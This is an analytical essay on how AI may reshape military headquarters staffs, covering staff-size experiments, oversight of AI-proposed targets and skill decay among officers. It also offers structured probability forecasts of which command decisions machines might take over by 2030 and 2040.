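A large headquarters is easy to find because it needs many vehicles and sends many radio signals. War on the Rocks argues that AI makes smaller, more dispersed staffs possible. It proposes making the deepest cuts among the people who produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge that information. A smaller staff may also lose less time to meetings, because each specialist section has to coordinate with all the others.

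The staff college experiment shows how much labour software might save. Fourteen students took about five hours to analyse a mission by hand, or about 70 person-hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, or 4 person-hours, including an hour to set up the agents. The experimenters rated the AI briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. This was a single trial, and the score measured resemblance to the students' work, so a better answer could have scored lower.

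A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI under more demanding conditions at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, report that the brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which they consider much faster than most brigades manage. For one order, the plans officer described the operation aloud for 20 minutes, and the staff had a first draft half an hour later. People still devised the courses of action, and the commander still set the intent, decided what risk to accept and kept the authority to fire.

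The software also made mistakes that could have killed people. It gave wrong unit names, invented names for points on the map, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the officers could not report errors that nobody noticed. They recommend naming someone to check each type of document and keeping a single current version of it.

The brigade kept its staff and used the time the software saved for thinking. An army that cuts staff as soon as software saves time will not get that extra thinking.

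*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, proposes three designs for a smaller staff. In the "networked" staff, each section keeps a few people and its own agent, which makes the staff vulnerable if the links between agents fail. In the "relational" staff, groups of agents write competing plans and a person chooses among them, so the design depends on that person's skill and survival. In the "adaptive" staff, a small team guides agents through planning, execution and assessment, and feeds the results into the next plan.

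The adaptive staff scored highest against Chinese plans for a blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. But the scores came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which had also helped to develop the designs. About ten officers in each of three workshops discussed the output, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results only illustrative. Strohmeyer also worked for Scale AI, whose software the study used. The designs are worth trying, but the study is very weak evidence that any of them would work in a war.

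One reason to have spare planners is that they make it more likely a section can still write orders by hand when the network fails. Suppose an order takes two planners to write, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wounded, absent or asleep at the time. A section with only two planners has a 19 per cent chance of being unable to write the order. With four planners, the chance falls below half a per cent. This assumes that each planner's availability is independent of the others', so the four should not all work in the same tent.

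Cutting junior staff may also create a shortage of experienced officers later. Many officers learn to recognise a bad estimate by writing estimates for years. If the army removes those jobs, it will have to find another way to give officers the experience that a small headquarters depends on.

War on the Rocks recommends that the Pentagon test staff designs in a chosen headquarters. Such a trial should compare a full staff with a smaller one, give both the same software, then cut the network on the third day and remove a section chief from each.

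### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a much larger reorganisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" that would speed up the use of robotic systems across all the services, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Each service would also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included a robot-warfare command under a four-star general in its draft defence bill.

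A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's powers, 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Vincent notes that a new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress.

Congress might not pass the legislation or provide the money for the command. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but that its passage was in doubt. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that the planned $350 billion for defence "is not going to happen" but that about $100 billion might have better prospects (Defense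 Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the defence bill was also weak. As of early December 2026, the command had an approved mission and a timetable, but no permanent commander or secure funding.

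The command's mission is mainly to build and sustain uncrewed forces, which does not settle who approves a strike at the river. If the command lends a drone unit to the brigade, the order will have to state whose limits the drones follow.

### Teaching officers to question machines

Rainey also asked the War College team how to develop a workforce that can "ask the right questions and frame decisions". Part of Frazier and colleagues' answer was about teaching methods, such as virtual reality and very short lessons that soldiers can take anywhere. These may work well for learning to use a new sensor, but they don't show an officer which questions to answer with it.

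In a July 2025 War College wargame described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), a team turned to a GPT-4o system as soon as the rules allowed. The system's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took half an hour to notice. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Someone should have asked at the start what resources the plan needed and whether the force had them.

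In an exercise earlier that month about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems can't reason about what their data omits, but the exercise is poor evidence for that because the students missed Taiwan too. It does show that people and software can overlook the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, want planners to think about a problem before consulting the software.

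Officers can learn good questions by practising on real output. An officer looking at the shortlist of three vehicles at the river might ask:

- Which vehicle came fourth, and what separated it from the third?
- How old is the newest image?
- What would we expect to see if this were a civilian lorry?
- Which single report, if false, would change the ranking?

Instructors can plant faults in some plans, as in the tests of targeting reviewers, and time how long officers take to find them. At Fort Polk the brigade's executive officer reversed the roles and used software to question the staff, for example about what would happen to the fires plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This use of AI is low-risk because a bad question wastes only a minute.

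Officers also need experience using each tool on the specific task they will give it. Nichols cites a model that solved a robotics problem in all six attempts, though it would take an expert 30 hours, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A model that succeeds at hard tasks may therefore still fail at easy ones. The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) argues that officers should also learn to build agents. Each headquarters needs a few people who can do this, but most officers would gain more from learning where the agents fail.

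### Keeping skills that machines replace

In a study published in 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying for a headquarters because nearly all the work there is mental.

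Doctors may lose skill quickly once they start using AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, the figure for procedures done without AI was 22.4 per cent. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workloads may explain part of the fall.

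Evidence from military staffs is much thinner. The experiments at Fort Polk and the staff college measured how people worked with software, but didn't test what the same people could do without it a year later. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* argues that software could sharpen officers' skills by freeing them for harder problems. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it.

The simplest remedy is for staffs to plan without machines at set intervals. The best interval is unclear, so a brigade could start by planning one problem in four unaided and have outsiders score the plans. If the unaided scores fall from year to year, the staff needs more practice. Staffs should train with the software shut down in some exercises and running on bad data in others, which is harder to notice. There are precedents for this kind of practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots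 fly by hand when conditions allowed, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars.

New officers should learn to plan by hand first, because someone who has always used the software may never acquire the skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose "narrative audits", which record commanders' reasoning. Commanders should write at least part of the record before they see the software's recommendation, because otherwise they may only be finding reasons to agree with it.

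### Signs that the division has failed

An approval rate near 100 per cent is the best-known warning sign, but it means little until the army knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose tests show that 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers approve 498 of 500. About 25 of the 500 were probably wrong, so the reviewers probably approved at least 23 wrong targets. If the software were wrong only once in 500, the same approval rate would be no cause for concern.

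The army can judge an unused override in the same way. If an officer ought to overrule the software in 2 per cent of cases, the chance that none of 300 cases needs an override is about 1 in 430. An officer who overrides none of them may have stopped looking, or may find overruling too much trouble. Some systems might require a written reason to reject a recommendation but only a click to accept it. The army should make accepting and rejecting equally easy.

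Other signs appear in the records. An officer may take 15 seconds to approve a file that takes two minutes to read. The staff's own option may start to resemble the software's, or disappear from the briefing. A temporary permission may still be active a month later. Very frequent overrides are also a bad sign, because they suggest that the tool is poor or that nobody trusts it.

When the signs appear, the commander can add reviewers or send them fewer cases. If neither is possible, the table should show that the machine now makes the decision, and the commander should seek whatever approval that requires. The commander can't let the machine give permission to strike, because the law requires a person's judgement, so the brigade would have to strike fewer targets.

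## Forecasting the division for 2030 and 2040

A brigade can rewrite its table of authorities before each operation, but an army takes much longer to replace its vehicles and colonels, so it has to estimate now what machines will do in the 2030s. The two War College teams gave General Rainey such estimates in 2023 and 2024, and some of them can now be compared with what has happened since.

### The 2023 assessment

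Adams and colleagues placed each warfighting function on four scales. The social interaction scale runs from software that can't hold a conversation to software that behaves much like a person. The autonomy scale runs from a human in the loop to a human out of the loop. The breadth scale runs from AI built for one task to AI that handles many, and the robotics scale runs from pure software to machines that act in the physical world.

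The team used the nominal group technique, in which members usually write down their own answers before they discuss and score them together. It averaged the scores and checked them against 30 short reports its members had written on subjects such as batteries and mobile networks. In 2023, it judged, most military applications were narrow, not very social and far from robotic, and kept a human in the loop. It expected this by 2040:

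| Function | Expected by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Command and control | Conversational, broad AI; people mostly on the loop; software replacing or assisting many staff officers |
| Intelligence | A virtual analyst that people can talk to; people on the loop, with little change in autonomy |
| Movement and manoeuvre | Robots as regular members of units; people on the loop; batteries a limit |
| Fires | Far more robots; munitions that rank and engage targets by themselves |
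| Protection | People mostly on the loop, because defences must react fast |
| Sustainment | Sharply more robotic and autonomous, with some of the likeliest early successes |

The team called most of these changes "highly likely", a term from a published list that gives each term a probability range. "Unlikely" means 31 to 45 per cent, "likely" 56 to 70, "highly likely" 71 to 85 and "almost certain" 86 to 99.

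The team also stated its analytic confidence, meaning how good the basis for a forecast is. For example, a forecaster can be confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The team rated its overall confidence as moderate because the questions were complex, the time was short and no member was an expert.

The warning was fair, because five people who have read the same 30 reports do not provide five independent opinions, so averaging their scores removes less error than it seems to. Some of the probabilities also don't fit together. The team gave an enforceable international standard for AI a 31 to 45 per cent chance by 2035, but said in one chapter that it was highly likely that each country would still have its own rules beyond 2040. That seems to leave at most a 29 per cent chance of a common standard by 2040.

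The forecast of a virtual headquarters has a similar problem. The team called it likely that many staff officers would work outside the command post in such a headquarters. It expected this to depend on 6G networks, AI that runs on devices near the front, chips modelled on the brain, and holographic displays. Its separate reports rated progress in two of these technologies as highly likely and in the other two as likely. If the headquarters needs all four and they succeed or fail independently, multiplying the midpoints of the ratings' probability ranges gives 0.78 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.78, or 24 per cent. A headquarters could manage without holograms, so 24 per cent is too low, but forecasters should state which technologies are essential.

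### The 2024 assessment

Frazier and colleagues used ethics to address Rainey's question about which functions would stay with people. They drew six criteria from the ethicist Rushworth Kidder's three ways of reasoning about a dilemma: following rules, caring for others and seeking the best outcome. They then rated people and machines on these criteria for 2024 and 2040, again using group scoring.

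In 2024 they rated people above machines for flexibility, maximising utility (getting the most good from a decision), and noticing and responding to emotion. They expected that by 2040 machines would become more flexible by learning, and therefore better at maximising utility, but only slightly better at noticing emotion. They also expected better data to make people more consistent.

These scores don't show whether a person or a machine should choose a bridging site, since a decision may require a lot of flexibility but very little emotional response. The team based its forecasts about particular functions on separate chapters, each written by one officer.

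The chapter on crises calls it highly likely that commanders will remain the only decision-makers on strategy at the highest level through 2040. It argues that AI can't adequately reproduce human rationality and intentions, and that strategy involves moral judgement, knowledge of other cultures and an understanding of what an adversary wants. It also appeals to democratic principles. That argument could apply however capable machines become, so the forecast may hold even if machines overcome the limits on which the other arguments depend.

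The officer who wrote the forecast claimed high confidence but had worked alone and used no structured method. The team's checklist for confidence includes collaboration and structured methods, so "moderate" would have been easier to defend.

The team thought it highly likely that commanders would use AI to spot morale and welfare problems early, and almost certain that people would still deal with them, because machines lack emotional intelligence. However, another chapter forecast that military AI would likely gain nearly complete emotional intelligence by 2035. If that happens, the case for keeping morale with people will need other grounds, such as shared danger and the right to appeal to someone who can be held to account.

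The team also named three tasks likely to be crucial for people working with machines in the 2030s:

- **Perspective-taking** means understanding what a machine can do and how it differs from a person. The chapter cites Chaz Firestone of Johns Hopkins University, who wants "species-fair" comparisons that allow for the different constraints on each.
- **Performance monitoring** means following how people and machines are doing and noticing when a machine needs correction.
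- **Conflict resolution** means dealing with disagreements in the team, including those that arise when a machine doesn't do what people expected.

This list is useful because machines create much of the work on it, and a study of existing staff jobs would miss that work. But people are not necessarily good at the crucial tasks left to them. Research on automation bias shows that they are often poor at monitoring a machine that usually works.

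To show that common-sense reasoning was difficult for AI, the team cited 2019 results from a test of finding the most plausible explanation, on which machines scored 68.9 per cent and people 91.4 per cent. These results were already old, and they predated the language models that the officers were using for their own research. The team concluded that full "artificial wisdom", which would combine ethical decisions, empathy and learning, was unlikely by 2040.

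An annex lists AI's scores on about three dozen tests, mostly from 2023, and for many of them estimates how long AI would take to surpass people. It doesn't explain how the team made the estimates, and some rows have no human score for comparison.

### Five forecasts checked in late 2026

| Forecast | Stated chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: people stay in the loop of AI systems through 2030 | 71–85% | Disputed, because of how the team defined the loop |
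| 2023: an enforceable international AI standard by 2035 | 31–45% | None for weapons; UN experts have two years to draft a text |
| 2023: China overtakes the United States in AI by 2030 | 56–70% | Not yet; the strongest public models are American |
| 2024: technology companies focus on intelligence, fires and sustainment | "Unlikely" | Already happening in intelligence and fires |
| 2024: AI passes experts on a test of graduate-level science | In 4 to 6 years | Happened within months |

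The first forecast can hardly fail, because Adams and colleagues counted a weapon as having a human in the loop if a commander or programmer was accountable for it. By that standard, even Ukraine's Hornet drones, which reportedly find and track targets themselves, have a human in the loop. Under the usual definition, the forecast was wrong from the start about some weapons, which Adams and colleagues acknowledged already operated without a human in the loop once activated. It has held up better for American strikes, since the Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

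The team never defined "international standard" in its treaty forecast, so it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act counts as one. The Act came into force in 2024 and is enforceable in 27 countries, but it excludes military uses. For military AI, the forecast of 31 to 45 per cent now looks too high, because states opposed to a treaty can block one at the UN talks.

The first team expected China to take the lead by 2030, but a year later the second team thought the United States would likely still have its advantage in 2040. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. That supports the second team's forecast so far, though an army's advantage also depends on how widely it uses AI.

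The 2024 team was most clearly wrong about technology companies and the speed of AI progress. It expected the larger civilian market to draw these companies away from intelligence, fires and sustainment. But Palantir's Maven became the main US targeting software, reportedly running partly on Claude, a commercial model. On GPQA, a science test, the annex put AI at 41 per cent and experts at 72.5 per cent. In September 2024, four months after the team finished, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten experts on the hardest part of the test. The annex also allowed more than five years for SWE-bench, a programming test on which AI had solved 4.8 per cent of the problems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had solved about 81 per cent of a checked subset.

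### Older forecasts, wrong in both directions

In October 2000 Congress set a goal that by 2015 a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles would be uncrewed. Planners had to treat this as possible, although it was not a forecast. In 2004 no vehicle got eight miles along the course in DARPA's first desert race for driverless vehicles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. But in 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army programme that was to include armed robotic vehicles. By 2015 the Army had bought thousands of small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but it had no fleet of uncrewed combat vehicles.

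The military also expected too much of machines in the 1960s. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recalls that planners thought air-to-air missiles would make dogfighting obsolete. The services largely stopped specialised training in air combat and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, they lost one aircraft for every two they shot down. The Navy then set up the TOPGUN school and, from 1970 to 1973, shot down more than 12 aircraft for each one it lost. The Air Force worked on its missiles and aircraft instead, and its ratio did not improve. The two services fought under different conditions, so training may not explain the whole difference.

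But Herr underestimated computers. He expected people to still outperform them substantially at the most advanced thinking in 2030, and concluded that operational planning, intelligence analysis and command would "almost certainly stay within the human realm". One of his examples was chess, in which people working with ordinary programs had beaten specialised supercomputers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, the best software also produced far more workable plans than officers under stress.

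Even so, people still command. Herr also argued that machines are expensive, that the Pentagon tends to buy costly systems in small numbers, that military culture values human courage, and that nobody had settled who would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. These arguments about what armies buy and allow have held up much better than his argument about the brain.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the reverse error in 2016, when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans, whereas most radiologists do much else. An army could repeat both mistakes with intelligence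 analysts. If software reads drone video cheaply, commanders may ask for more video and for more people to judge what it means.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a March 2025 article, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. Many people accused the article of accepting company leaders' hype, but its figures turned out to be too low.

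Forecasts over a single year have done better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best end-of-2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. People can apparently project a trend one year ahead quite well, but the War College teams were looking 16 or 17 years ahead.

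### Why fielding lags

A company that trains a better model can copy it to thousands of computers within days. Civilian customers also pay for more progress than any army could afford. Forecasters who judge AI by the last version they used will therefore tend to underestimate later versions.

Even if AI improves faster than expected, a robot still needs a chassis, batteries, spare parts, a radio that works under jamming and a mechanic who can repair it. If an ability that planners expected in 2030 arrives in 2026, a 12-year weapons programme that starts when it arrives will finish in 2038 instead of 2042, so the machine will still be unavailable for most of the 2030s. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania describes a similar gap in the wider economy. He accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks why growth, jobs and daily life have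 changed so little.

Software that runs on computers an army already owns avoids much of the delay, so armies may routinely use machines to advise on command decisions before they routinely use them to drive trucks. That would reverse the order planners expected. In 2023 the Army's Willie Nelson thought logistics was the most likely use of AI and autonomy on the battlefield, AUSA reported. By July 2026, however, the Army had declared its new command software ready to spread across the force, while its plans for robotic platoons were in doubt.

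Armies field new machines faster in wartime, as Ukraine has done with ground robots. An army at war will accept a crude machine that a peacetime army would spend years testing, so any forecast for 2040 depends partly on whether a large war breaks out before then.

### Three questions in place of one

The question "Will machines choose between plans by 2035?" combines three others: whether software can do it well enough, whether an army will have that software in regular units, and whether the rules will allow its use. A forecaster should estimate the probability of a yes to each in order, assuming a yes to the earlier ones, and then multiply the three probabilities. Estimating each one separately would count some obstacles twice. Armies rarely write rules permitting systems they don't own, so a separate estimate for permission would already include the chance that the army never acquires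 the software.

The event needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2035, the US Army has software in regular brigades that is authorized to choose a brigade's course of action in a real operation, and orders follow without anyone approving the choice. The event counts even if someone has the power to stop it. The inputs below are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

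1. **Can it?** Software chooses at least as well as an experienced staff, with poor data and against an enemy who adapts: 70 per cent.
2. **Is it fielded, if it can?** Regular brigades have it, beyond a few experimental units: 50 per cent.
3. **Is it permitted, if fielded?** The rules let it choose without approval: 15 per cent.

The chance is 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.15, or 5.25 per cent. An army might also field and trust software that isn't good enough. If the chance of fielding such software is 20 per cent and the chance of permission is 5 per cent, this adds 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.3 per cent. The total is about 5.5 per cent.

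Permission gets the lowest figure because approval takes so little of the available time here. A brigade with six hours to pick a bridging site loses almost nothing if its commander spends five minutes on the decision. However, only doctrine reserves this choice for the commander, so the Army could change the rule without asking Congress. Under the revised targeting doctrine, AI is already expected to initiate some actions while people monitor them.

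If software were certain to be good enough, the main result would rise only from 5.25 to 7.5 per cent, while doubling the chance of permission would raise it to 10.5. A sceptic who chose 50, 30 and 5 per cent would get less than 1 per cent, and someone who expected a major war and chose 90, 70 and 40 would get about 25. They disagree most about permission, so discussing how good the latest model is would do little to settle their disagreement.

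The wording of the question matters as much. If each of three major armies has an independent 5.5 per cent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one will is about 16 per cent. Their decisions aren't really independent, since the armies draw on similar technology and watch one another. An outsider might also never learn what the Chinese or Russian army allows.

### Estimates for 2030 and 2040

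The same method gives very different results for other decisions. These figures are also illustrative, apply to regular US brigades, and leave out the small chance that the Army fields software that isn't good enough.

| Event | By end of | Can | Fielded, if it can | Permitted, if fielded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software drafts most courses of action the commander sees | 2030 | 90% | 60% | 95% | 51% |
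| | 2040 | 98% | 90% | 95% | 84% |
| Driverless vehicles make most routine deliveries | 2030 | 60% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| | 2040 | 95% | 60% | 95% | 54% |
| Drones hunt vehicles in a set area without approval for each strike | 2030 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| | 2040 | 95% | 80% | 65% | 49% |
| Software chooses the course of action without approval | 2030 | 40% | 10% | 5% | Under 1% |
| | 2040 | 90% | 70% | 25% | 16% |

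The lowest figure in each row shows which kind of news is most informative. For driverless deliveries the lowest figure is for fielding, so a budget that pays for hundreds of trucks is stronger evidence than another successful demonstration. For the choice between courses of action it is for permission, so a sentence in a manual granting that permission would matter more than a budget or a demonstration.

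The best sign of ability would be an exercise in which software outperforms experienced staffs against human opponents who have had time to study it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) pairs an easier task that AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year with a harder one that it had about a 20 per cent chance of managing. An army could pair its tests the same way, using clean data and a scripted enemy in the easier one, and false reports and an enemy who is trying to win in the harder one.

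A forecaster should measure fielding by counting the brigades that have the equipment, mechanics trained to repair it and money for spare parts. Signs of what machines will be permitted to do include the next version of Directive 3000.09, the final text of the defence bill, and any order that lets a plan go ahead unless somebody objects.

It helps to decide in advance how far a sign should move the estimate. Suppose the Army lets software choose plans without approval in a major exercise in 2029. The chance of such an exercise might be 60 per cent if permission for real operations will follow by 2035, and 10 per cent if it won't. If the estimated chance of permission was 15 per cent before the exercise, it rises to (0.15 × 0.60) ÷ (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.10), or 51 per cent. With the other two inputs unchanged, the forecast rises from about 5 per cent to 18 per cent.

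### Who should make the forecast

An officer working alone, as many of the War College authors did, is a poor choice of forecaster. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites controlled trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals, and argues that discussion and updating are essential. Good Judgment sells the work of such teams, so it has an interest in the conclusion. An army could still easily follow the advice by asking a planner, an engineer, a lawyer and a supply officer to write down their three probabilities separately, compare reasons, revise their estimates, and repeat the exercise every year.

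The forecasting team can also use AI systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several now forecast about as well as superforecasters on its test. One of them breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. Good Judgment disputes the comparison, partly because the human forecasts were frozen, while superforecasters normally keep updating theirs. AI forecasts on this subject need extra caution because superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI, and a system that merely matches them may make the same error.

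The team should keep every forecast, with its date and reasons, and score it once the outcome is known. If its estimates of ability are repeatedly too low and its estimates of fielding too high, it can correct each error separately. In a single combined forecast, the two errors could cancel out, and the forecast might look accurate for years.
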